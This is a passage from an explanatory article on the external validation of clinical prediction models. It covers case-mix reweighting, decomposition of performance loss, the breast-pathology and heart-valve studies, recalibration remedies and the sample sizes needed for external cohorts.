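Reweighting uses the patients' recorded characteristics instead of the model's predictions. Researchers give some external patients more weight than others, so that together they resemble the training cohort, and then recalculate the performance. The weights come from a membership model, which estimates the probability π that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the training cohort:

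weight = π / (1 − π) × n_ext / n_train

The last factor corrects for the different sizes of the cohorts. Suppose a model that classifies tumours does worse at the external hospital only for late-stage disease.

| | Internal test | External cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage patients | 400 | 20 |
| Late-stage patients | 100 | 80 |
| Accuracy, early stage | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, late stage | 70% | 60% |
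| Accuracy, all patients | 86% | 66% |

The two groups contain 420 early-stage patients, of whom 400 are internal, so π is 400/420 and the odds are 20. Each early-stage external patient gets a weight of 20 × 100/500 = 4. For late-stage patients, the odds are 100/80 = 1.25 and the weight is 0.25. The weighted external cohort counts as 80 early-stage and 20 late-stage patients, the same proportions as the internal cohort, and its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. The mix of stages accounts for 18 of the 20 points lost, and the remainder is 2 points.

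Researchers could instead reweight the internal patients to match the external ones. That gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%, so case mix would account for 12 points of the fall, leaving 8. Both answers are correct, because the model's 10-point loss of accuracy in late-stage disease lowers overall accuracy more where such patients are more common. Researchers who report only "the part due to case mix" should therefore state which cohort they reweighted.

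To reweight an AUC, researchers weight each pair of patients by the product of their individual weights. For any measure, the internal figure has to come from patients held out of training. Otherwise, the part of the fall not explained by different patients will include the advantage that any model has on patients it was fitted to.

Reweighting assumes overlap: every kind of patient in the cohort being imitated must also occur in the cohort being reweighted. If the external hospital had no early-stage patients, weighting could not make up for their absence. Having very few is almost as bad, because little information is left after weighting. A common measure of that information is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 100² / (20 × 4² + 80 × 0.25²), or about 31, so the 100 weighted external patients provide only about as much information as 31 unweighted ones. With 2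 early-stage patients and 98 late-stage ones, it would be about 3.

The method also assumes that the cohorts don't differ in any unrecorded way that affects performance. Suppose the late-stage tumours at the external hospital were smaller and harder to classify, but nobody had recorded their size. The fall from 70% to 60% would then be due to the patients, but the calculation would still put it in the remainder. An unrecorded difference that makes the external tumours easier to classify can also conceal a real failure.

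### Comparing the patients that both cohorts share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing one cohort as the standard. They compare performance on a "shared distribution", in which a kind of patient counts for a lot only if it is common in both cohorts. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the training cohort and q of the external one, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

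pq / (p + q)

In the tumour example, this is 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.16 for early-stage disease and 0.2 × 0.8 / 1 = 0.16 for late-stage disease, so each stage makes up half of the shared mix. With that mix, accuracy would be 80% at the training hospital and 75% at the external one. The fall from 86% to 66% then has three parts.

| Step | Accuracy | What a large fall would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix to shared mix, with internal accuracy | 86% to 80% | The external cohort has more of the patients whom the model already found difficult |
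| Internal accuracy to external accuracy, with the shared mix | 80% to 75% | The model does worse on the same kinds of patients |
| Shared mix to external mix, with external accuracy | 75% to 66% | The model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in training |

A membership model supplies these weights too, after a correction for cohort size. Each training patient's weight is the probability of belonging to the external cohort, and each external patient's weight is the probability of belonging to the training cohort. Patients who clearly come from one cohort therefore count for little. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual patients cannot dominate the result as they can in ordinary reweighting. But the middle step describes only the kinds of patients found in both cohorts, who may be a small minority. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the first and third steps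 is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating both as effects of a different population.

The decomposition works for accuracy and the Brier score, but not directly for the AUC, which averages over pairs.

The paper's examples are not medical, but one shows the effect of an unrecorded variable. The researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, and deliberately left education out of the data. The model's accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment. Without education in the data, the decomposition put a substantial part of the loss in the middle step, as if the same kinds of people had different chances of employment in the two states. A new model trained in West Virginia with education as an input reached 70% in Maryland. Hospital data could mislead in the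 same way if, for example, neither hospital recorded how frail its patients were.

In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The decomposition correctly attributed most of the loss to the third step. When young people were merely overrepresented in training, it attributed more of the loss to the first step. This was useful because reweighting the existing training data then raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

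For images, researchers have to run the decomposition on a network's features, and the result depends on which features they use. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite photographs, an ordinary one and one that had learned features that make older and newer photographs hard to tell apart. For the second network, less of the fall in performance came from a difference in features, but more came from a changed relation between features and labels, and it did no better than the ordinary network on the newer photographs. Making two cohorts look alike to a network can therefore shift the fall from one part of the decomposition to another without reducing it.

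### Similarity scores in the Dutch heart-valve registry

Outside teams often lack the training records that a membership model needs. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose using an autoencoder to score each external patient's similarity to the training data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original values from them. It reconstructs patients like those it was trained on more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error indicates how unusual a patient is. The developers can train the autoencoder once and share it without sharing any records.

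The researchers also argue against using a logistic membership model to measure similarity, because it learns what separates two cohorts rather than what is typical of the training cohort. In simulations with two variables, logistic regression sometimes gave higher similarity scores to points further from the training data, while the autoencoder's scores fell steadily with distance.

What to do with the scores depends on where doctors will use the model, and the researchers distinguish two scenarios.

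If the model is for the hospitals that supplied the training data, researchers use the external patients only to test its robustness. They first reweight these patients to resemble the training cohort and check whether performance matches the internal result. Each patient's weight is their similarity to the training data divided by their similarity to the external data. The researchers then examine how performance changes as patients become less similar to the training cohort.

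If the model will be used at the external hospital, its performance on the whole external test cohort is the relevant result, because that cohort represents the hospital's patients. Splitting the cohort into patients who are similar to the training patients and those who are not helps explain the result. A patient counts as similar if the autoencoder's error for that patient is no larger than the 90th percentile of its errors for the training patients.

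The researchers tried both approaches on a national registry of patients who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter. They used data on 10,693 patients from the five largest hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had served as the external one. The clinical model was not a deep-learning model, although the similarity measure was. They measured performance with the Brier score, where lower is better.

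| External hospital | Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Severe symptoms (NYHA class III) | Catheter through the groin | Gap from internal result after reweighting | Dissimilar group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | 51.5% | 80.2% | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | 44.3% | 95.3% | No gap to begin with | Small |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 93.8% | Smaller or gone | Small |
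| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | 64.6% | 88.4% | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | 33.5% | 55.8% | Remained | Substantial |

The hospitals were almost identical in age and sex, with mean ages from 78.5 to 80.0 and between 51% and 54% men.

At four of the five hospitals the model did worse than in the internal test, and at three of those the difference in patients explained most or all of the gap. In the clearest case, Hospital 4, the error rose only gradually as patients became less similar, then jumped in the least similar tenth, although the ordinary external result had suggested that the model did not transfer. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model was still suitable for the hospitals it came from, provided that an automatic check flagged very unusual patients.

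The gap remained at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% in the training hospitals. Reweighting raised the hospital's mortality rate only to 2.8%. The researchers suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics had a different risk at Hospital 5. That may be right, but lower mortality alone should improve a Brier score. A model that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.033 where 3.4% of patients die and 0.027 where 2.8% do. The worse score therefore suggests that the model was also wrong about which patients would die, or that chance played a part, since only about 45 of the hospital's 1,672 patients died.

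In the second scenario, the error was markedly higher among dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. The Brier score exaggerates such differences if the dissimilar patients are also sicker. Predicting a 10% risk for everyone in a group where 10% die gives a score of 0.09, about three times the score for predicting 3% in a group where 3% die, although both sets of predictions are correct on average. AUC also differed, so mortality probably doesn't explain the whole difference in error.

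Weighting may not make the cohorts match, because each weight is a ratio of two similarity scores based on an autoencoder's error, which is not a probability. Researchers who use this method should recalculate the standardised mean differences after weighting to check the match.

### The breast slides from Granada

Case mix explained most of the falls in performance in the heart-valve study, but none of the fall in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), which tested deep-learning models on images of breast tissue.

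The models sorted slides into benign, atypical and malignant. Atypical lesions lie between harmless overgrowth and cancer, and whether a lesion counts as atypical can decide whether a woman has surgery. Pathologists also find them hard to classify, and agreed with the reference diagnosis in only about half of such cases in one earlier study. Using BRACS, a public collection of 547 slides from 189 patients, the researchers trained a separate network on the features from each of four pathology foundation models. They then applied the networks unchanged to 118 slides from a hospital in Granada (50 benign, 15 atypical and 53 malignant). The BRACS slides came from Leica scanners and the hospital's from Philips scanners.

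Across the four foundation models, the average AUC for the three classes fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88 on BRACS to between 0.82 and 0.86 in Granada. Specificity fell much further at the threshold the researchers had chosen for triage, which was meant to clear some benign slides so that pathologists could concentrate on the rest. On BRACS, the models detected about 95% of atypical and malignant slides at this threshold, with a specificity of 0.48 to 0.53, so they cleared about half of the benign ones. In Granada they detected 97% to 100%, but specificity was between 0.00 and 0.07, which means that each model cleared at most three or four of the 50 benign slides.

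Nearly half of the atypical slides in BRACS showed flat epithelial atypia, which is especially hard to recognise, but only one atypical slide from Granada did. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reweighted BRACS to match Granada's mix of subtypes and recalculated the AUC for telling benign from atypical slides.

| Benign against atypical | AUC across the four foundation models |
|---|---|
| BRACS | 0.75 to 0.79 |
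| BRACS, reweighted to Granada's case mix | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Granada | 0.45 to 0.60 |

If only the mix of lesions had changed, the networks should have done slightly better in Granada, but some did no better than guessing. The drop left to explain is therefore larger than the one observed. Adjusting for how common each diagnosis was did not explain the result either. Reweighting by subtype cannot rule out other differences between the patients, such as age or breast density, but these would need a very strong effect to produce a gap this large.

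Differences between the images are a better explanation. A classifier could tell small patches of the hospital's slides from BRACS patches with an AUC of 1.00, even from fat, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. This alone does not show that the difference caused the errors, since a network can ignore a detectable difference, but two other results suggest that it did. The networks scored the hospital's benign slides 0.41 to 0.97 standard deviations closer to lesions than they had scored benign slides in BRACS. The benign slides' features had also shifted in almost exactly the direction that separates the two centres, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers attribute the shift to differences in how the centres acquired the images. The slides came from different laboratories as well as different scanners, so we cannot tell from the study which mattered more.

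### Attempts to correct the Granada result

If a difference between images caused the loss, removing it should restore the specificity. The researchers tried several ways of removing it while keeping the original threshold.

| Correction | Virchow2 | H-optimus-1 | Prov-GigaPath | UNI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Match each feature's mean and spread to BRACS | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
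| Match the correlations between features as well | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Erase the direction that separates the centres, then retrain | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Standardise the colours of the images | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Standardise colours, then match mean and spread | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Train the network to ignore the centre, using a third collection | 0.17 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

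Most of the gains were tiny compared with the original specificity of about 0.5. UNI2's specificity rose more, but its sensitivity fell from 1.00 to 0.87 when the researchers matched the mean and spread, and to 0.89 when they erased the direction between centres. Matching the mean and spread raised UNI2's AUC for benign against atypical slides by only 0.01. It mainly lowered all the scores relative to the threshold, so the network cleared more benign slides and missed more lesions.

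Choosing a new threshold for the hospital did not solve the problem. The researchers set one on 100 of its slides, picked at random, aiming for a sensitivity of 90%, and tested it on the other 18. Mean specificity over 200 random draws was between 0.23 and 0.45. No threshold can separate benign from atypical slides if the network ranks them in nearly random order.

Because these corrections only partly worked, the cause is less certain than the perfect identification of the centre might suggest. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the images differ in harmful ways besides colour, and that the corrections missed these. Some of the loss could also come from unrecorded differences in the tissue.

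### How much the small numbers matter

With 15 atypical and 50 benign slides, the 95% interval for an AUC extends roughly 0.17 either side of the estimate. The best result in Granada, 0.60, is just compatible with the lowest prediction from reweighting, 0.77, but the worst, 0.45, is not compatible with any of the predictions. The evidence for a fall in specificity is much stronger. Specificity depends only on the 50 benign slides, and chance is very unlikely to explain a drop in the number cleared from about 25 to three or four.

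The finer distinctions were tested on very few slides. Usual ductal hyperplasia, a harmless overgrowth, resembles atypical ductal hyperplasia, and the networks ranked the two in the wrong order, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.41. But that comparison used only 8 slides of one and 11 of the other. The 95% interval for H-optimus-1 ran from 0.19 to 0.65, so its ranking may not have been reversed.

A second external cohort supports the finding that the networks score benign tissue from new places as too suspicious. In 517 cases from HISTAI, a public collection, the Virchow2 network had a specificity of 0.22, compared with 0.50 on BRACS slides of the same subtypes (95% interval for the difference, 0.19 to 0.38). The HISTAI cohort had only 14 cases of atypical ductal hyperplasia, so it adds little about atypical lesions.

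The AUC for telling atypical ductal hyperplasia from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on BRACS to between 0.92 and 0.96 in Granada. Each BRACS slide has the label of its most severe lesion, so a slide labelled as carcinoma often contains atypical tissue too. In Granada, a pathologist had picked slides with a single subtype, which makes the two groups easier to separate. This difference in labelling and selection therefore raised the AUC for this pair, while different images probably lowered another figure at the same hospital. Neither change was visible in the average AUC for the three classes.

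### How far AUCs fall across many models

Individual studies cannot show how large a fall is typical. Four reviews can, although none of them covers deep learning on images.

| Review | Models | Deep learning? | Typical change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Machine learning in intensive care | Some, but the average does not separate it from other methods | AUC down by 0.037 |
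| Wessler and colleagues | Published cardiovascular models | No | Down by 11% |
| Gulati and colleagues | Published cardiovascular models, tested in clinical trials | No | Down by 49% |
| Retel Helmrich and colleagues | Regression models for brain injury | No | Up by 8% for the soundest models, down by 18% for the weakest |

The percentages measure how much of the model's AUC above 0.5, the value for guessing, is lost, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of 50%. For a model with an internal AUC of 0.85, a fall of 0.037 is a loss of about 11%.

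Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that warn of deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 included an external test, so the average fall in AUC of 0.037 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052) describes only those 84. The models used structured hospital records, as the review excluded images and free text. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the tests and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not say how much of these changes was due to case mix. Two American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83% of the externally tested studies, so the average may not hold for hospitals elsewhere.

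In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), clinicians graded 1,702 external tests by how closely the external cohort was related to the original one, considering the care setting, eligibility rules, treatment, period and length of follow-up. Median discrimination fell by 3.7% in closely related cohorts, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distantly related ones.

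The trend is clear, but relatedness leaves most of the variation unexplained. A quarter of the tests in distantly related cohorts showed no fall, and another quarter showed a fall of more than 42%. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90 across its 94 external tests. After adjustment for other factors, distant relatedness lowered discrimination by 9.8 percentage points. Who did the testing mattered about as much, with adjusted results 9.8 points better when the developers published the external test together with the model than when an unconnected team published it later.

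A model can look worse in distantly related cohorts simply because their patients have a narrower range of risk. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used benchmark values to check this in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They ran 158 external tests of 104 models on data from clinical trials, whose eligibility rules tend to select patients who are similar to one another. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original cohorts and 0.64 in the trials, while the median benchmark was 0.68. The researchers attribute about half of the fall to case mix. Subtracting the medians gives two thirds, but not every model had a published original AUC, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

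The split varied by disease. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the benchmark was 0.71, so nearly all of the fall was due to the patients. In heart failure and in healthy populations, the split was more even. Among cohorts that clinicians judged closely related to the original, the fall was smaller, and case mix accounted for about two thirds of it.

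These estimates depend on how spread out the predictions are. The median calibration slope in the trials was 0.64, so the predictions were too extreme. If they were already too extreme for patients like those in the original cohorts, the benchmarks were too high, and case mix explains more than half of the fall. If instead the predictors had weaker effects in the trials, the estimate of about half still holds.

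In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) collected 245 external tests of 18 models for patients with traumatic brain injury. They rated how closely the cohorts in each test were related, and 67% of the tests were rated distantly related. But they left this rating out of their regression because there were few models and the ratings varied little, so the study does not show whether relatedness affected performance.

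When models were built on an ordinary cohort and tested in a clinical trial, discrimination fell by 18 percentage points more than when both groups came from the same type of study. When models were built on a trial and tested in a cohort, there was almost no difference. This is indirect evidence about case mix, because it is the pattern to expect if trials have a narrower range of patients.

The same study also suggests that some of the apparent fall comes from high AUCs reported in the original cohorts. Models with a high risk of bias, usually because of small samples or poor statistical methods, lost far more discrimination than models with a low risk. The median AUC in the original cohorts was 0.86 for high-risk models and 0.78 for low-risk models, but the external medians were almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.80. The high-risk models therefore fell further mainly because their original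 AUCs were higher, probably because of overfitting. Reweighting the external patients would not remove this part of the fall.

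## What should be concluded and done once the cohorts have been compared?

The same external AUC can support different conclusions, depending on how far the patients differed from the training cohort.

| Patients | Performance | What the result supports | Rival explanations | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Held | Reproducibility | The test was too small to reveal a fall | Confidence intervals for both the AUC and calibration |
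| Similar | Fell | Overfitting, or a difference that the table omits | Chance, equipment, labels, unrecorded severity | An internal figure from held-out patients, then a comparison of images and labels |
| Different | Held | Transportability to patients like those tested | Easier patients hid a loss, or the differences don't affect the model | Benchmark AUC, reweighting, results by subgroup |
| Different | Fell | Worse performance in those patients, from an unknown cause | Patients who are harder to rank, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, equipment | Benchmark AUC or reweighting, then calibration and image checks |

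Each measure should be interpreted separately, because one cohort can fall into two rows. In the thrombosis example, cohort A closely resembled the training cohort and the model's AUC fell only slightly, but its predictions were clearly too high on average.

When a model performs worse on an external cohort whose patients resemble those in the training cohort, case mix is an unlikely cause. If internal performance was measured on held-out patients, overfitting is unlikely too, and the most likely causes are differences in equipment and labels. Scanning the same slides on both hospitals' machines would isolate the effect of the scanner, and having one group of radiologists label images from both hospitals would isolate that of the labels.

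Performance can also stay the same because two effects cancel. Suppose a well-calibrated model has an AUC of 0.80 both internally and at another hospital, where the spread of predicted log-odds is a quarter wider. The wider spread makes patients easier to tell apart by risk and should have raised the AUC to about 0.85, so the model has lost about 0.05. This loss would be visible at a hospital with an ordinary range of patients. Comparing the observed AUC with the benchmark AUC reveals the cancellation, as does reweighting if the recorded characteristics account for the wider spread.

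If the model performed worse in a cohort of different patients and the benchmark fell just as far, the model is ranking those patients about as well as its own predictions allow. Correcting its probabilities will not raise the AUC.

### The hospital's own patients

*Targeted validation* gives the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. Those results are relevant to its use in Manchester, but a London hospital needs evidence about London patients.

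Comparing the training and test cohorts helps to explain the model's test result. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs to know whether that result applies to its own patients, so it should compare those patients with the test cohort, which it can do before recording any outcomes.

Suppose an external test found a specificity of 92% in patients under 60 and 80% in older ones. Among the test patients without the disease, 70% were under 60, so overall specificity was 88%. If only 30% of disease-free patients at the adopting hospital are under 60, the hospital should expect a specificity of 0.3 × 92% + 0.7 × 80% ≈ 84%. This calculation doesn't use the training cohort. It assumes that specificity within each age group is the same at both places, and it requires the study to report results by age.

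### Remedies and the data they need

| Remedy | Local data needed | Shifts it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for prevalence | How common the outcome is | Prevalence shift | Concept shift in general. It can make predictions worse under covariate shift |
| Update the intercept | Predictions for a sample of patients, and how many had the outcome | Prevalence shift, or a concept shift that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor | Predictions that are too extreme, or in the wrong order |
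| Update the intercept and slope | Each patient's prediction and outcome | Overconfidence, or a concept or acquisition shift that stretches or compresses all the scores alike | Patients in the wrong order |
| Reset the threshold | The same, with many patients both with and without the outcome | Any shift that moves the scores but keeps their order | Patients in the wrong order, or inaccurate probabilities |
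| Refit the model | Inputs and outcomes for many patients | Concept and acquisition shifts, and covariate shift towards patients who were rare in training | Information missing from the inputs |
| Restrict the intended population | Results for each subgroup | Any shift confined to a recognisable group | A shift that affects everyone |

Adjusting for prevalence multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, which is correct only if prevalence is all that changed. Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of the training cohort and 20% of a clinic's patients because the clinic has more diabetics, and the model already predicts every patient's risk correctly. The adjustment would count the effect of diabetes twice, multiplying the odds by 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25 and turning a correct prediction of 20% into 36%.

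Updating the intercept avoids this mistake because it uses the model's predictions for the clinic's own patients:

logit(new p) = a + logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and a is the model's calibration-in-the-large. At the diabetes clinic, the predicted risks already sum to the observed number of events, so a is zero and the model doesn't change.

Updating the slope as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close together:

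logit(new p) = a + b × logit(p)

With a = 0 and b = 0.75, a prediction of 80% becomes 74% and one of 20% becomes 26%. Researchers estimate a and b with a logistic regression of the outcome on logit(p). In these equations, p can be the output probability of a network or a regression. Neither update changes the AUC, provided b is positive.

Rescaling every coefficient by a single slope cannot correct a model if the effects of some predictors have changed more than others. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updated a model for couples having IVF. Updating the slope shrank every coefficient by about a quarter, so the coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg went from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting the model instead put that coefficient at −0.006, almost no effect, and reversed the sign of the coefficient for male infertility, from −0.101 to 0.051. *Transparent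 reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates work poorly in such cases and that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects. It also tells them to measure the original model's performance before changing anything.

Refitting a model often improves it little more than updating its slope does. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports Brier scores (lower is better) for a model that classifies early pregnancies, including ectopic ones.

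| Version of the model | Later patients | Patients elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.172 | 0.286 |
| New intercept | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| Refitted | 0.157 | 0.266 |
| Extended with a further predictor | 0.150 | 0.262 |

Recalibration achieved more than 90% of the improvement that refitting did, but a closed testing procedure selected refitting in both datasets. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* also used this procedure, which compares the original model with progressively larger updates and selects refitting only if the evidence for new coefficients is strong enough. Like any significance test, it can select a change too small to matter.

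*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* updated a model repeatedly over time and found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. A neural network has many more parameters to re-estimate than a regression, so it is more likely to overfit a small local sample. A refitted model also needs testing on patients whose data were not used to refit it. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* avoided adding predictors because that is close to developing a new model, which would need its own external test.

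Resetting the threshold is useful when a network's scores are not meant as probabilities. If doctors act at a fixed risk, such as 10%, recalibrating the probabilities is better. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease, who should not be the ones used to choose the threshold. A new threshold cannot correct a poor ranking of cases, as the Granada slides showed. Harmonising the images or features is another option for acquisition shift, but ComBat, one such method, made results worse more often than better.

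A hospital can restrict the intended population without any data, for example by excluding children because nobody has tested the model on them. But to show that the model works in everyone who remains, researchers need enough patients in each important subgroup. If they choose the exclusions after seeing the results, they also need to confirm them in new patients, because the model can perform badly in a small subgroup by chance.

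### Choosing a model from summary data

A hospital choosing between several published models may have no suitable records for testing them. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (April 2026), Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues proposed choosing the model whose training cohort had the outcome rate closest to that of the hospital's own patients. The hospital needs only that one summary figure for its patients.

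The study included 3,245 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The patients came from Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic in the United States, and from Rotterdam, Yokohama, Clermont-Ferrand and Graz. Five cohorts had surgery alone and five also had chemotherapy. The share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62% with surgery alone, and from 10% to 60% with chemotherapy. The researchers used Cox regression and two methods based on decision trees, none of which is deep learning, to train survival models on each cohort, and tested each model on the other cohorts that had the same treatment.

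For the Johns Hopkins surgery-alone models, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, a measure of calibration, was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was about as common as at Johns Hopkins, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where it was much rarer. A study that tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have concluded that they generalise.

For surgery alone, the model from the cohort with the closest outcome rate always had the smallest or second-smallest calibration gap. The rank correlation between the difference in outcome rates and the calibration gap was 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy. A measure that compared the full distribution of covariates and outcome gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.74.

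Part of this relationship is almost arithmetic, because a model's average prediction stays near its training cohort's outcome rate unless the new patients' covariates differ in ways that change its predictions. Five-year survival without recurrence differed by 40 percentage points between Johns Hopkins and Graz, so a large gap between predicted and observed outcomes was likely. The P values are also too small, because they treat 20 pairs of cohorts as independent when each cohort appears in eight of them. A hospital that knows its outcome rate and can run a model on its patients could instead correct the average prediction with an intercept update. The study did not compare the two approaches.

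Bertsimas and colleagues also checked whether the better-matched models would improve decisions, using net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × z / (1 − z)

Here n is the number of patients and z is the risk at which doctors would treat. At a threshold of 20%, four unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment. A useful model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody. At Johns Hopkins, the Yokohama and Rotterdam models were useful over a range of thresholds, while the Cleveland and Graz models had little or no advantage. Even a well-matched model may not be useful. In Cleveland, the well-matched Graz model was reasonably calibrated, but it predicted a recurrence risk of about 20% to 45% for nearly everyone and mostly did no better than treating everyone.

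The researchers also proposed a method for developers that uses a published meta-analysis instead of data from the new hospital. They divided the training patients into eight bands of predicted risk and weighted them so that the bands matched a distribution simulated from the meta-analysis. Average external calibration improved for three of the five surgery-alone training cohorts and four of the five with chemotherapy, while discrimination hardly changed. The researchers credit the gain mainly to correcting concept shift. However, the weights depend only on predicted risk, so they change the mix of patients but not the outcome rate among patients with the same characteristics. The method is therefore strictly an adjustment for covariates, and it may have helped because the models did not fit every kind of patient equally well.

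### How large an external cohort must be

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model instead of using the old rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Researchers choose how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be, calculate how many patients each interval requires, and use the largest number.

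One example is a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, and estimating the ratio of observed to expected outcomes requires 423. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. In simulated tests of 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model could appear badly miscalibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0% to 30%.

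For the AUC, the calculation uses this standard error, where c is the expected AUC, N the number of patients and φ the share with the outcome:

SE² = c(1 − c) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − c)/(2 − c) + c/(1 + c))] / (N²φ(1 − φ))

For an AUC of 0.80, it gives the following sample sizes.

| Share with the outcome | Patients for an interval of ±0.05 | Cohort needed for the same precision in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of it |
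|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 470 | 2,350 |
| 10% | 840 | 4,200 |
| 5% | 1,580 | 7,900 |

The breast-scan study of HER2 had 44 external patients, half of them positive. In a sample that size, an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.93, too wide to tell whether performance held or fell. Even an interval of ±0.05 would be too wide to detect a fall of 0.037, the average found in intensive-care models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.85 to 0.81, a study needs about 1,400 external patients if 20% have the outcome, assuming the internal AUC is known exactly.

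Subgroup results are the weakest part of most external tests. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can calculate sample size within subgroups, for instance to ensure a precise estimate for a minority group. Their method also allows for uncertainty about the model's true performance, and can aim for a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision. For a COVID-19 model, they found that choosing correctly between using the model, treating everyone and treating nobody requires considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A hospital that only has to make that choice could therefore run a smaller study.

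Some uncertainty about a model's performance comes from its finite training cohort, so a larger external cohort cannot remove it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separated this uncertainty from that due to the test cohort. They used 1,231 patients to train a model that predicts death after a heart attack, and tested it on 1,717. The training cohort accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score, 36% in the AUC and 78% in the calibration slope. The usual interval for the slope, which reflects only the test cohort, was 0.91 to 1.34. Including both sources widened it to 0.67 to 1.58. The wider interval matters to a committee that expects the developers to rebuild the model. A hospital that will use one fixed version can rely on the usual interval, because that version's coefficients won't change.

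### Deciding when no test is final

Even good results from dozens of places cannot guarantee good performance in the next one, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues. For the COVID-19 mortality model tested in 24 cohorts, the ratio of observed to expected deaths in a new cohort could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89.

Performance also changes over time at the same hospitals. Researchers built models of acute kidney injury on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and followed the models' performance until 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the condition became less common. A successful model can also make its own predictions wrong, because the recorded death rate falls below the predicted one if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent their deaths.

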